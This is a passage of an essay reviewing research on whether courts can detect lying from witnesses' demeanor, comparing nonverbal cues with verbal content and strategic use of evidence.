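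Some judges expect this too, like the one in British Columbia who distrusted a man partly because he fidgeted. Vincent Denault and the law lecturer Danielle Bozin analyzed 602 Australian cases from 1986 to 2020. According to Newswise, they found 45 judgments, 14 of them on appeal, in which a court explicitly used a witness's body language or other nonverbal behavior to assess credibility. A third of these references were too vague to show which behavior the judge meant. Some lawyers in the cases cited poor eye contact as a sign of lying, while others urged judges to be careful in interpreting the manner of Aboriginal witnesses.

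Forty-five out of 602 is only about 7%, but judges don't have to write down every impression that influenced them, and may not be aware of some. On the other hand, a remark about body language doesn't always concern honesty. One Australian judge wrote only that a witness had looked agitated. In a 2020 Ontario judgment that Denault quotes, the judge thought eye contact helped in deciding whether to accept a guilty plea.

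Judges also disagree about what the signs mean. *Non-verbal cues in eyewitness testimonies do not predict accuracy or credibility assessments* (Raver, Lindholm and Alm, 2025) describes an earlier study in which some judges thought exaggerated calm about a traumatic event could signal dishonesty, while others took the opposite view.

### Why psychologists expected lies to show

Ekman and Friesen made the classic scientific argument for watching a liar's body in *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception* (1969). They thought liars could give themselves away in two ways. Leakage reveals the hidden information itself, as when someone who claims to be content briefly looks angry. A deception clue, such as a smile that lasts too long, shows only that something is wrong.

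Ekman and Friesen reasoned that people learn to manage their facial expressions because others watch and comment on them, whereas almost nobody comments on feet. They therefore predicted that liars would control their faces best, their hands less well and their feet and legs worst, and that observers would find good clues in the places they usually ignore. They thought the face would also leak signs of deception, but mostly in expressions too brief for an untrained observer to notice. Liars might make less eye contact out of guilt, or more in a calculated effort to seem candid.

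Ekman and Friesen's example of the most difficult kind of lie was a murderer testifying to a jury. The murderer's life is at stake, and the jurors know they may be hearing lies. The jurors can focus entirely on watching, while the murderer has to perform and also judge whether the jurors are convinced. If the theory is right, a courtroom should be one of the best places to catch a liar by watching.

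Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, breaks cue theories into three steps: lying puts people in a different state of mind from telling the truth, that state produces visible or audible signs, and observers can therefore detect lies by noticing the signs. Theorists disagree about which state matters. Ekman emphasized emotion, and others emphasize the mental effort of keeping a story straight.

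The first two steps can both fail. An honest witness who is afraid of not being believed may be in much the same state as a liar, and a frightened liar may hide the fear well. Ekman argues that when experiments find no signs of lying, the liars had too little at stake to feel much. Levine objects that this reasoning is often circular, because the only evidence that the stakes were too low is that no signs appeared.

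### What liars do

The main test of these ideas is *Cues to deception* (2003), in which Bella DePaulo and colleagues combined 1,338 estimates of how 158 possible cues relate to lying. Nearly three quarters of the cues were unrelated to lying and most of the others were only weakly related, according to *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026).

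The table shows some of the cues researchers had studied most often, using figures Levine compiled from the review. The effect size d compares how senders behaved when lying and when telling the truth, and a positive number means liars showed more of the cue. The last column roughly estimates how often an observer would be right if they measured that one cue perfectly and used the best cutoff, with equal numbers of lies and truths.

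| Cue | Studies | d | Accuracy from this cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye contact | 32 | 0.01 | 50% |
| Hand movements | 29 | 0.00 | 50% |
| Shifts in posture | 29 | 0.05 | 51% |
| Fidgeting | 14 | 0.16 | 53% |
| Higher vocal pitch | 21 | 0.21 | 54% |
| Seeming nervous | 16 | 0.27 | 55% |
| Amount of detail | 24 | −0.30 | 56% |

Liars made as much eye contact as people telling the truth, so looking away, the most popular sign of lying worldwide, is about as useful as guessing. The belief that liars are nervous is more accurate, but honest people seem nervous almost as often. In their leakage theory, Ekman and Friesen expected liars to have the least control over their feet and legs, but in 28 studies of these movements, the difference between liars and truth-tellers was small enough to be due to chance.

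Even the small effects in the table may be exaggerated. The effect size for vocal pitch fell from 2.26 in a 1981 review to 0.21 by 2003, and the effect size for dilated pupils fell from 1.49 to 0.39. Levine also found smaller effects for the cues that researchers had studied more often. Luke's *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019) uses simulations to explain how this could happen. If studies are small and journals mostly publish positive results, even a useless cue can appear to work until enough evidence accumulates.

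Almost all of the 2003 evidence came from Western countries, but a later experiment in China had fairly similar results. Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Nonverbal cues to deception*, had 25 people take money from a wallet and then deny it to an interviewer in a police uniform. Another 25 truthfully described the poker game they had been playing when the money supposedly went missing. The liars reported more nervousness, guilt and anxiety, as the first step of the theory predicts.

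Only one of the seven behaviors the researchers analyzed clearly differed between liars and truth-tellers. The liars touched their bodies or faces about 6.5 times a minute, compared with 3.2 for the truth-tellers. They also spent slightly longer looking away, but that difference was not statistically significant. With seven independent tests at the usual threshold, there is about a 30% chance that at least one will show a difference by chance alone, so the self-touching result needs repeating. In the 2003 review, this kind of fidgeting had no relation to lying.

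### Signs that change from one liar to the next

Lies may still affect behavior despite these averages. In a 2014 analysis that Levine describes, Hartwig and Bond looked at how well researchers could separate lies from truths within a single study by combining all the cues they had measured. Accuracy averaged about 68%, much better than that of human observers, but the cues that worked in one study usually didn't work in the next.

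Part of the reason is that a researcher who measures ten behaviors in 100 interviews can use software to find whichever formula for combining them best fits those interviews. The formula will do worse on new people because it also fits patterns that arose by chance. Levine recommends testing each formula on a second set of interviews before publishing it, but researchers in this field seldom do.

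Levine also thinks that some of the differences are real but peculiar to one person on one occasion. In a 2005 experiment, he and his colleagues taught some observers four cues that earlier research had linked to lying, and taught others four cues that it had found useless. The group taught the supposedly valid cues did worse than both the other group and observers with no training. The researchers then checked the recordings and found that three of the four supposedly valid cues were signs of honesty in the two senders shown.

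The two senders also differed from each other much more than their lies differed from their truths, with effect sizes of up to 2.72 between the senders and at most 0.35 between lies and truths. To read a witness's behavior, a judge would therefore have to know how that person acts when lying and when telling the truth. A spouse might know this, but a court has no set of the witness's confirmed lies to compare the testimony with.

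### Wrong signs or weak signs

Hartwig and Bond compared the two explanations for poor lie detection using a lens model. The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed this method to study how people use signs they can observe to judge something they can't, as a doctor uses symptoms to judge whether a patient has cancer. It divides the observers' accuracy into three parts, each a correlation where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

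1. How well could a statistical formula predict from the senders' behavior whether they were lying? The answer was .36, which is low.
2. How well could a formula predict from behavior which senders the observers would judge to be lying? This was .63, so the observers used behavior fairly consistently.
3. How closely did the predictions of the two formulas agree? They agreed almost perfectly, at .93.

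Multiplying the three numbers gives .21, the correlation between observers' judgments and the truth. If observers gave every sign exactly the right relative weight, the third number would rise to 1, but the correlation would rise only to .23. In other fields where researchers have used lens models, the first number averages .80. If behavior predicted lying that well, the same observers would reach a correlation of .47.

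So people detect lies poorly mainly because the signs are weak. However, Hartwig and Bond calculated the .93 from the other figures, assuming that the errors of the two formulas were unrelated. If the errors are as closely related as is typical in other fields, the figure is between .73 and .86. Even then, perfect weighting of the signs would raise accuracy only to about .27. The behaviors in the studies also included aspects of what people said, such as its plausibility, so the figure for demeanor alone would probably be lower than .36.

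This close match is surprising because people's stated beliefs about lying are so inaccurate, but people don't seem to judge the way they say they do. In the 19 groups of senders whose eye contact researchers had measured, those who made less eye contact were only slightly more likely to be judged liars (a correlation of .15). Observers reacted more to general impressions, and tended to disbelieve people who seemed incompetent or ambivalent.

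Observers' main mistake was to read too much into weak signs of lying. The average strength of the correlation between a behavior and being judged a liar was .25, compared with only .09 for actually lying. Hartwig and Bond found no behavior that observers clearly took as a sign of lying when it was a sign of honesty, or the reverse.

Correcting beliefs about gaze may therefore improve accuracy less than hoped. Stated beliefs could still matter more in court than in an experiment, because judges write down their reasons and jurors have to persuade each other. A juror who distrusts a witness on a vague impression may mention the witness's eyes because that sounds like a reason, and the other jurors may accept it. Hartwig and Bond also suspect, but did not test, that professionals who often think about lying may judge more in line with the stereotype.

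### Teaching people better signs

Training does not help much, as we would expect if the problem is that the signs of lying are weak. In the first of three reviews of training experiments that Levine summarizes, trained observers were right 58% of the time and untrained observers 54%. The gain came from catching more lies (55% instead of 49%), while accuracy on truths fell slightly.

Much of this small gain may not come from learning about cues. In one of the 2005 experiments, the researchers identified the cues that distinguished lies from truths in their own recordings and taught them to observers, which no court could do. These observers reached 58% accuracy, compared with 56% for observers taught useless cues and 50% for those with no training. Both kinds of training made observers more suspicious.

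Bogaard and colleagues tested whether people who already have more accurate beliefs about lying are better at judging it. They asked 246 people about 17 features of what a speaker says, such as contradictions, and then had them judge whether eight statements were true. On average, people were right about only five or six features. For example, about 60% thought that liars correct themselves more often, when truth-tellers do.

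Knowing the right verbal cues does not help much by itself. People with more accurate beliefs about these cues rated true statements as slightly more credible (a correlation of .14), but they were no better at spotting lies. When people had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive", the accuracy of their beliefs was not significantly related to their judgments, even for true statements.

### People who look honest

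Some people seem honest or dishonest regardless of whether they are telling the truth. In *Sender Demeanor* (2011), Levine and colleagues tested how much this affects the accuracy of lie detection. They chose people who struck observers as especially honest or dishonest and created two kinds of test. In one, the honest-looking people told the truth and the dishonest-looking people lied. In the other, they did the reverse.

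Observers were right roughly 70% to 80% of the time when honest people looked honest and liars looked dishonest. Their accuracy fell to only 30% to 40%, much worse than guessing, when people's manner didn't match the truth. Experienced agents also took part and did worst with liars who looked honest.

Accuracy in the two kinds of test averages about 55%, close to the result of a typical experiment. An overall accuracy of 54% may therefore mean that observers are right about most people whose manner happens to fit the facts and wrong about most others, rather than that they have a slight ability to read everyone.

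An honest witness who looks evasive to one judge will probably look evasive to the next, and so may be at a disadvantage every time they testify. When two judges, or 12 jurors, agree that a witness seemed dishonest, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because they may all be reacting to the same misleading manner.

Witnesses can do little about some of the features that affect whether people believe them. Hartwig and Bond found that observers were less likely to suspect people of lying if they had babyish faces (a correlation of −.37) or pleasant expressions (−.44).

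Raver and colleagues found a similar disadvantage for people testifying in a second language, in an experiment on honest mistakes rather than lies. Witnesses watched a silent 36-second film of a violent assault, then described it over Zoom in either English or their native Swedish. The researchers selected 36 witnesses and checked 680 of their statements against the film, finding 201 wrong. Swedish observers rated the witnesses who spoke English slightly less credible (4.5 out of 7, compared with 4.9), although the two groups were equally accurate.

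The researchers also recorded 12 kinds of behavior, including fidgeting, smiling and shifts of gaze, and found none reliably related to whether a statement was correct. This is evidence against the old judicial claim that watching witnesses shows how well they observed and remembered. None was related to the credibility ratings either, but with only 36 witnesses, a modest relation could easily have gone undetected. The witnesses' own confidence was a slightly better guide to accuracy, averaging 88% for correct statements and 80% for wrong ones, so a court may learn more by asking witnesses how sure they are than by watching their eyes.

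### Why the beliefs last

People keep believing in these signs partly because they, like judges, seldom find out when they were wrong. Someone who dismisses an honest but fidgety stranger as a liar will probably never learn the truth. Hartwig and Bond suggest that people may get enough feedback in everyday life to develop fairly sound intuitions. But that feedback would not necessarily correct the explanations people give when asked how they spot a lie.

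Those explanations may come from moral ideas about lying. Bond and DePaulo argue that people imagine a liar as tormented by guilt and fear of exposure, and so unable to look an honest person in the eye. People rarely see themselves this way when they lie, because they usually think they have a good reason. A witness who lies to protect a brother, or who has repeated a false story for years, may not feel tormented.

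Experience can also seem to confirm these beliefs. Most people can remember a liar who looked away but, as Levine points out, they don't have the hundreds of other cases that would show how little looking away meant.

Training then makes these beliefs seem like expertise. Levine notes that one American company, John E. Reid and Associates, teaches lie detection and interrogation to thousands of law enforcement professionals each year. Denault quotes an interrogation manual that says a change in someone's usual eye contact "can be sign of stress and possible deception", provided it comes at the right moment and as part of a cluster of other behaviors. An honest suspect who glances away at the wrong moment may still be judged deceptive. With so many conditions, an instructor can always blame a failure on the student for misapplying the method.

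## Whether laboratory results hold for real trials

People who teach lie detection often reply that the experiments are too artificial to count against them. Buckley, who co-wrote a police interrogation manual, argued in 2012 that people in laboratory studies have little reason to care whether anyone believes them, and that lies become easier to detect as studies get closer to real life. Hartwig and Bond (2014) describe and test this argument in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*.

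Defenders of demeanor evidence can fairly object that trials differ from laboratory experiments. In a typical experiment, a student tells a stranger a minor lie for less than a minute and loses nothing if caught. A witness may testify for days under hostile questioning, with custody of a child or a prison sentence at stake, in front of jurors who then compare their impressions. But these differences don't necessarily make lies easier to detect at trial, and some make them harder to detect.

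### Liars with something to lose

If fear and guilt give liars away, as Ekman argues, liars with more to lose should be easier to catch. Experiments give this limited support. Bond and DePaulo found 20 studies in which researchers gave some senders a motive to succeed and others none. Observers judged the motivated senders slightly more accurately (d = 0.17). This is perhaps two or three percentage points, given that a d of 0.24 in the same review went with a gain of 3.65 points. When Bond and DePaulo instead compared studies of motivated senders with studies of unmotivated ones, accuracy was 53.9% and 53.4% respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

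Motivation had a clearer effect on how honest people looked. On silent video, observers believed 54% of unmotivated speakers but only 47% of motivated ones. Motivation made no difference to how honest people sounded. Bond and DePaulo argue that people who badly want to be believed become afraid of failing, and that this fear makes them look like the tormented liar of popular belief, whether or not they are lying. An innocent defendant facing a long sentence has good reason to fear not being believed.

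Hartwig and Bond examined senders' behavior rather than observers' judgments, and asked whether liars differ more from honest people when they are motivated. Across 144 groups of senders, predictions based on combined behavioral cues correlated with the truth at .55 for highly motivated senders and .54 for those with no special motive. The correlation was .55 when strong emotion accompanied the statements and .51 when it did not, and it barely changed between monologues, interviews and ordinary conversation. None of these differences was statistically significant.

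The findings suggest that a tense setting affects honest people about as much as liars, which would leave the difference between them unchanged. They are good evidence against the idea that high stakes make lying obvious, but only 16 of the 144 groups were highly motivated, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect.

### Preparation, familiarity and questioning

A witness usually has months to prepare. In 15 studies that varied preparation, observers were slightly worse at judging planned statements than unplanned ones (d = 0.14), and planned statements seemed a little more honest. A comparison across separate studies gave a less clear result, but nothing in it suggests that preparation helps the observer. Preparation therefore probably makes honesty harder to judge at trial than in the laboratory.

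Experimenters also decide who will lie, so some of the lies they study come from people who hate lying and do it badly. Bond and DePaulo count this among the limitations of the research. In a lawsuit, people choose for themselves whether to lie, and a party who knows that they lie badly may settle or avoid testifying. The remaining liars could well be better than average at lying.

Long exposure to a witness should help judges and jurors detect lies. In experiments, observers were nearly four percentage points more accurate when they had seen the speaker beforehand, but they were also more trusting. After adjusting for other differences between the studies, Bond and DePaulo found that observers called 62% of statements true when they had already seen the speaker, compared with 55% when they had not.

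Observing a witness in court may also be less useful than it seems. A witness who is relaxed when giving an address and tense when answering an accusation may be reacting to the accusation rather than lying. Vrij, in *Why Professionals Fail to Catch Liars and How They Can Improve*, says that a fair comparison needs truths and lies of a similar kind, which even researchers find hard to obtain.

Jurors watch witnesses rather than talk with them, but talking with the sender doesn't seem to improve accuracy either. In experiments that compared people who took part in a conversation with people who only watched, the two groups were about equally accurate, but those who took part were more likely to believe the sender. Across all studies, people believed 65% of the statements made to them directly, while onlookers believed about 56%.

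Lawyers have long claimed that hostile questioning exposes liars. *Cues to Deception and Ability to Detect Lies* (Vrij, Mann and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which interviewers, some using an accusatory style, questioned 120 mock suspects about a staged event. Police officers who later watched the recordings were no more accurate with accusatory interviews than with other kinds, but they wrongly accused more truthful suspects after accusatory interviews than after ones in which the interviewer mainly gathered information. Cross-examination can still expose a liar by producing a contradiction or an answer that other evidence disproves, both of which would also appear in a transcript.

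### Twelve observers instead of one

Most experiments test people one at a time, whereas jurors decide together. Simply pooling their opinions could help a little. If 12 jurors were each right 54% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 61% of the time, with a coin toss to break ties. But jurors who watch the same witness don't make independent mistakes, since some liars look honest to almost everyone.

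Discussion might improve lie detection more than voting does. In four experiments published in 2015, the psychologists Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley found that small groups who discussed a speaker were better than individuals at telling lies from truths, mainly because they caught more lies. Research on other kinds of group decision is less encouraging, and some jurors in the Edinburgh mock trials shared mistaken ideas about eyes and hands during discussion. Still, defenders of demeanor can fairly criticize the standard experiment for leaving out deliberation.

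### Lies told to the police and the public

The defenders' best evidence comes from real lies with serious consequences. *Police lie detection accuracy* (O'Sullivan, Frank and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 23 studies of police officers in eight countries and found that officers were significantly more accurate when the lies were high-stakes.

Wright Whelan, Wagstaff and Wheatcroft (2015), in *High stakes lies*, used 36 televised appeals from five countries, made by people whose relatives had disappeared or died violently. After 18 of them, a court convicted the person who made the appeal of involvement in the death or, in one case, a kidnapping. After the other 18, a court convicted someone else, or the relative turned up with no sign of a crime. The researchers included a case only if the evidence of guilt or innocence was overwhelming.

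The observers were 70 British police officers and 37 students, who skipped any case they recognized. The officers were right 72% of the time and the students 68%. The officers did better than the students only at spotting liars, and officers with longer careers were no more accurate. Observers were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, which is unusual in this research.

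These results are far above 54%, and luck is a poor explanation. The observers' majority judgment was correct in 33 of the 36 appeals. If each majority judgment had been a coin toss, the chance of at least 33 being correct would have been about one in nine million.

The selection of cases is a bigger worry. The sample could not include anyone who lied well enough to avoid conviction. If a strange performance on television led detectives to look harder at someone, bad liars were also more likely to be convicted and included in the study. Before each appeal, observers also learned how the speaker was related to the victim and whether the victim was missing or dead. If the liars included more husbands than parents, for example, observers could have improved their accuracy by using their ideas about who usually kills whom.

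Some appeals lasted less than 20 seconds and others more than two minutes, but observers were no more accurate with the longer ones. Wright Whelan and colleagues suggest that the observers may have been quickly recognizing a type of person who would kill a relative, rather than detecting a lie. A juror who did this would be judging the defendant's character from appearance, which Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr think courts should prevent.

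Studies of police interviews avoid that problem by comparing lies and truths from the same suspects. In the best known, *Detecting true lies* (2004), Mann, Vrij and Bull showed 99 British officers recordings of real suspects. The officers judged 54 truths and lies and were right 65% of the time. Wright Whelan and colleagues list five such studies, with accuracy between 64% and 72%.

To establish the truth in a related study of 16 suspects in cases such as murder, rape and arson, Vrij and his colleagues chose passages that reliable witnesses or forensic evidence had confirmed or disproved. One suspect, for instance, described in detail how he had helped to kill someone, and later denied any involvement. This is a sound way to identify a lie, but it again leaves out lies that nobody exposed.

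Some of this research also relies on very few senders, a weakness that Levine, Daiku and Masip warn about. One of the police studies used the interrogation of a single murder suspect. According to Bower, in *Some police see through killer's lies*, the suspect spoke a language the officers didn't understand. Some officers consistently knew when he was lying, while others did no better than guessing, or worse. Those who succeeded might not have done as well with another suspect.

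Carlucci, Compo and Zimmerman (2013), in *Lie Detection During High-Stakes Truths and Lies*, established the truth more directly. They showed students and police officers videos of routine traffic stops, with the search of the car at the end cut out. A driver counted as a liar if the search found incriminating evidence. Students were right 63% of the time and police officers 60%. This classification did not depend on a detective or jury disbelieving the driver, and accuracy was lower than with the televised appeals.

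Even if real lies are easier to detect, the signs seem to change with the setting, so a judge who learned them in one setting could misjudge people in another. *High-Stakes Lies*, a separate study by Wright Whelan, Wagstaff and Wheatcroft of relatives making public appeals, found that deceptive relatives looked away more, shook their heads more and made more speech errors. Vrij's 16 suspects paused more and blinked less when they lied, which he takes as a sign of hard thinking rather than nerves, but they did not look away or fidget more.

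Some of the officers' accuracy also came from what the suspects said. Mann and colleagues found that officers who said they paid attention to the suspect's story tended to be more accurate, while those who mentioned gaze and fidgeting tended to be less accurate.

### How much the objection is worth

Suppose the defenders are right about stakes, and courts do as well as the observers of the televised appeals, who averaged 71%. If a judge were equally accurate with liars and honest witnesses, an impression that a witness was lying would multiply the odds of a lie by about 2.4, instead of the 1.23 from ordinary experiments. A 30% chance of a lie would rise to about 51%. A 10% chance would rise only to 21%, so most of the witnesses who struck the judge as liars would still be honest.

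Demeanor would then be useful evidence, though still too weak to outweigh strong documents. The objection about stakes therefore weakens the general finding by making 54% an unreliable estimate for serious lies, but 71% is probably too high for a courtroom because of how the cases were selected. Deliberation may improve accuracy somewhat. The objections about familiarity and length make little difference, and preparation and hostile questioning are, if anything, reasons to trust a court's impressions less.

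### Why nobody has scored real verdicts

Researchers could settle the argument by checking how often judges and juries are right about whether real witnesses are lying, but no study has done this. They would need to know who lied, and cases usually go to trial because nobody can prove that conclusively. When conclusive proof exists beforehand, the case tends not to depend on anyone's demeanor.

Perjury convictions don't reliably show which witnesses lied. *LegalEye* (2025), a study of software meant to detect lies in court, cites an analysis of 230 court rulings in which judges rarely identified perjury. Exonerations reveal some mistakes, but mainly in cases where someone had a strong reason to keep investigating. Even a correct verdict doesn't show that a jury judged the witnesses' honesty correctly, because the jury may have relied on fingerprints or a phone record.

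The software study's developers collected short clips of courtroom testimony and interviews and labeled them truthful or deceptive mainly by how the case ended. If a court had found the speaker guilty, even a clip about an unrelated subject could count as deceptive. The developers acknowledge that a verdict is a legal outcome, not verified truth. Their software matched the labels for 97% of the English clips, but it may have partly learned to recognize the kind of person juries convict. The same study reports that people scored below 60% on an earlier set of 121 clips from real trials. That figure has the same weakness if the labels also came from verdicts, because a viewer who correctly disagreed with a jury would be marked wrong.

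### A test that could work

A better test would stage the disputed event and make the trial as real as possible. Researchers could bring pairs of strangers together on a pretext and let them make a deal over a substantial sum of money while a hidden camera recorded them. Later, each pair would dispute what they had agreed, and whoever won the case would keep the money. They would have weeks to prepare with lawyers before testifying and facing cross-examination. Afterwards, researchers would ask each person in confidence what they had really believed, to separate lies from honest mistakes.

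The researchers would then assign juries at random to watch the trial, listen to it or read a transcript. Every jury would have the same documents and the same amount of time to deliberate. If the juries that watched were right more often than those that read, demeanor would have helped them. The researchers could test judges the same way.

The experiment would need about 375 juries (4,500 jurors) in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 54% and 64% accuracy, if each jury decided one case. Fewer juries would be needed if each heard several short cases. The researchers would also need many different witnesses, and they could not ethically put anyone at risk of prison.

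Real trials could provide a rougher check. As soon as each witness finished, the judge could write down how likely it was that the witness had lied, and seal the estimate. Researchers would open it only if a recording or other decisive evidence later emerged. That would happen in only a few, unusual cases, and even then the evidence might not show whether the witness had lied. A film of the Langley intersection, for example, would have shown which driver had the green light, but not whether the other driver was lying or mistaken.

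## Whether judging words and evidence works better than judging manner

In experiments, observers detect lies somewhat better from a person's words alone than from the person's manner. They do better still when they can compare those words with facts that the person didn't know the observers had.

### What honest accounts contain

Honest people tend to give more detail than liars. In *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity*, Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021) put the difference at d = 0.55, nearly twice the figure in the 2003 review of cues.

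Liars may give fewer details because inventing them is hard, but they also leave details out by choice. *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which everyone carried out the same mission and the liars had to lie only about its purpose. The interviewers asked only what people had done, which the liars could describe truthfully, yet the liars still gave fewer details than the truth tellers. Liars say they keep their stories simple. An investigator might check any extra detail, and the liar has to remember it next time.

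A court would struggle to judge honesty by the amount of detail in an account. It usually has one account from a witness and no standard for how much an honest person would say, and some people talk more than others. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, observers who had to judge by the amount of detail were right only 23% of the time. Each observer saw one of two interviews, so a single talkative liar or terse honest man could have produced that result, and could mislead a judge in the same way.

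Liars find it harder to supply details that someone can check. A suspect who falsely says she was on the number 25 bus risks more than one who falsely says she was alone in her kitchen, because the police can look into the bus trip. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach*, a review of 28 comparisons, found that truth-tellers gave more checkable details (d = 0.49). The difference was larger for alibis but smaller when people had an incentive to seem credible, as nearly every witness does. It also grows when interviewers ask people to include details an investigator could verify, but an honest person who was alone in her kitchen still has none to give.

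Psychologists in Germany and several other countries assess testimony using Criteria-Based Content Analysis, which looks for 19 features thought to be more common in true accounts, such as unexpected complications and unprompted corrections. Some criminal courts accept expert evidence based partly on this method. Hauch (2015), in *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues*, recounts its use in the rape trial of Jörg Kachelmann, a German television weather forecaster. The forensic evidence was inconclusive. Two psychologists concluded that the accuser's statement was probably not based on real experience, reportedly in part because she described the alleged attack in much less detail than she usually gave. The court acquitted him in 2011.

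The table converts these differences into accuracy, again assuming perfect scoring and equal numbers of truths and lies.

| Sign | Effect size | Accuracy from this sign alone |
|---|---|---|
| Seeming nervous (for comparison) | 0.27 | 55% |
| Checkable details | 0.49 | 60% |
| Total detail | 0.55 | 61% |
| The 19 features, adults | 0.55 | 61% |
| The 19 features, children | 0.78 | 65% |
| Checkable details, when the interviewer asks for them | 0.80 | 66% |

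These methods do improve on watching for nerves, but they would still leave a court wrong about a third of the time or more. In *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, Brennen and Magnussen (2022) describe the trade-off between catching lies and rejecting true statements for the 19 features, using a more favorable estimate than the one in the table. An assessor who wanted to catch 95% of lies would also have to reject 75% of true statements, while one who wanted to reject only 1% of true statements would catch fewer than 9% of lies.

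Some methods of judging words work no better than watching a witness's eyes. Police and intelligence agencies use Scientific Content Analysis more than they use the 19 criteria of Criteria-Based Content Analysis. It treats a switch from "the car" to "the vehicle", for example, as a sign of deceit. Vrij and colleagues report that laboratory experiments have found no evidence that Scientific Content Analysis detects lies.

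### Consistency

Lawyers often attack witnesses for changing their story. If two versions conflict, at least one is wrong, but the witness may have misremembered rather than lied. Honest accounts also normally change between tellings, because people rarely report everything they remember the first time. Details they add later can look invented.

Liars prepare their first account and keep it simple, partly to avoid contradicting it later. A perfectly repeated story is therefore weak evidence of honesty, and small differences between tellings are weak evidence of lying. An unprompted correction is one of the 19 features treated as signs of truth, but a cross-examiner may present the same correction as proof that the first version was false.

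Brennen and Magnussen note that innocent people in experiments, as well as liars, contradict the evidence, so a contradiction is a reason to investigate further. It deserves more weight when it concerns something the person could hardly have forgotten, or when the story changes just after an awkward fact comes out. Their article's closing advice, that people are lying if they contradict themselves or the other evidence, goes too far.

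### Holding back what the questioner knows

An interviewer can make contradictions more informative by choosing when to reveal the evidence. Psychologists call this the strategic use of evidence.

Suppose someone has stolen money from a briefcase in a shop, and the police have found a suspect's fingerprints on the briefcase. If the detective starts by mentioning the fingerprints, a guilty suspect knows what to explain and can say he moved the briefcase while looking for something. An innocent suspect who really did move it will say the same thing.

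The detective therefore says nothing about the fingerprints and asks the suspect to describe his day, then asks whether he went into the shop and whether he saw or touched a briefcase. An innocent suspect has no reason to hide that he moved it. A guilty one, not knowing about the fingerprints, is tempted to leave out the briefcase or deny touching it. The detective reveals the fingerprints only after the suspect has answered. If the suspect has denied touching the briefcase, an innocent explanation would then contradict his answer.

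*Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (Hartwig, 2005) tested the method with this mock crime. Some students stole the money, and others did an innocent task that involved touching the briefcase. Observers were right a little over 60% of the time when they watched interviews with late disclosure, and a little over 40% of the time with early disclosure.

In Hartwig's next experiment, 82 police trainees each questioned one suspect. Half of them had first spent about three hours learning the technique. The trained group correctly judged whether the suspect was lying in 85.4% of cases, compared with 56.1% for the untrained group. Trained interviewers disbelieved 15% of honest suspects, while untrained interviewers disbelieved 43%.

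If those results held elsewhere, a verdict of "lie" from a trained interviewer would multiply the odds of a lie by about 5.7, compared with 1.23 for the average observer in ordinary experiments. If there was a 10% chance that someone was lying, the interviewer's verdict would raise it to 39%, and the average observer's would raise it to 12%. The interviewer's result is far better than any obtained by watching a witness's manner, but most of the people the interviewer disbelieved would still be honest.

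The usual benefit is probably smaller. In a later experiment with 59 American law enforcement officers, trained officers were right 65% of the time and untrained officers 43%. The gap looks large partly because the untrained officers did worse than guessing, and the gain over the usual 54% is 11 points. A review of eight studies found a difference of d = 1.06 in how well liars' and truth-tellers' statements fitted the evidence, which corresponds to about 70% accuracy. But Vrij and colleagues, who helped develop several of these interview methods, acknowledge that a few laboratories have done most of the research.

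Interviewers can also reveal evidence in stages. They might first say they have information that the suspect recently visited the central station, and later reveal that a camera filmed the suspect collecting a package there at 7:30 p.m. on August 24. A liar may change the story at each stage to fit the latest fact, leaving versions that don't agree.

Checking a suspect's account against the evidence works only if the evidence is accurate. *When the Evidence Is Incorrect* cites research linking fabricated evidence to false confessions. A witness's honest mistake could also make a truthful suspect appear to contradict the facts.

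The method also suits a police interview much better than a trial. In most civil cases, each side sees the other's documents before anyone testifies, so a dishonest witness has months to prepare a story that fits them. The method can still help a court if the witness gave an account, perhaps to an insurer or the police, before knowing what the documents would show. The judge can then compare the versions using only the written record.

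### Knowing the circumstances

Levine goes further in favor of evidence, arguing that listeners catch lies mainly by knowing enough about the circumstances to notice when a claim doesn't fit, and then by finding proof or getting the liar to confess. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, call evidence and confessions the two best ways to detect deception. Observers in the standard experiment get neither and know nothing about the circumstances, so on Levine's view we should expect them to do badly.

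In the Trowbridge hotel case, for example, the surveyor's figures cast doubt on Wynne's claim that his contract price included no profit, which watching him could not have done. The figures counted against him even though he seems to have believed his own story. When the English judges start with documents and probabilities, they rely on the same kind of knowledge.

People's beliefs about the circumstances can be wrong, however. Some of the Edinburgh mock jurors were sure how a rape victim would behave and disbelieved a woman who behaved differently. Levine's argument is strongest when the knowledge is specific and someone can check it, as with the surveyor's figures, and much weaker when the knowledge is really an assumption about what people like the witness would do. Confessions can be false too, so an investigator should check them against the other evidence.

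### Teaching people to listen

If words are a better guide than manner, training in verbal cues should help more. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 experiments that compared trained and untrained observers, and found that it does. Training based on what people said produced larger gains, while feedback and training on nonverbal cues or tone of voice had only small effects. Observers who learned signs of truthfulness became better at recognizing truths but no better at catching lies.

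Judging words helps most when the interviewer has drawn out verbal cues, for example by asking unexpected questions or having people tell the story in reverse. In experiments with such interviews, Vrij and colleagues report 76% accuracy for observers who knew which verbal cues to look for and 52% for those who didn't. Knowing the right cues seems to help much less without such an interview, as Bogaard and colleagues found.

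Critics doubt that the gains are this large. Levine and two colleagues reanalyzed an earlier set of these interview studies and found a much smaller benefit. The least reliable data produced the most favorable results. Brennen and Magnussen add that an observer who judges a series of statements learns what counts as long or detailed, whereas a court judging one witness has no other statements for comparison. They suggest scoring only each observer's first judgment to see how much of the benefit remains.

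### Software that reads transcripts

Software can count and weigh many features at once, and it applies the same standard to every statement. Researchers label statements true or false and turn the words into numbers, and the software finds the combination of features that best separates the two groups. It then classifies new statements.

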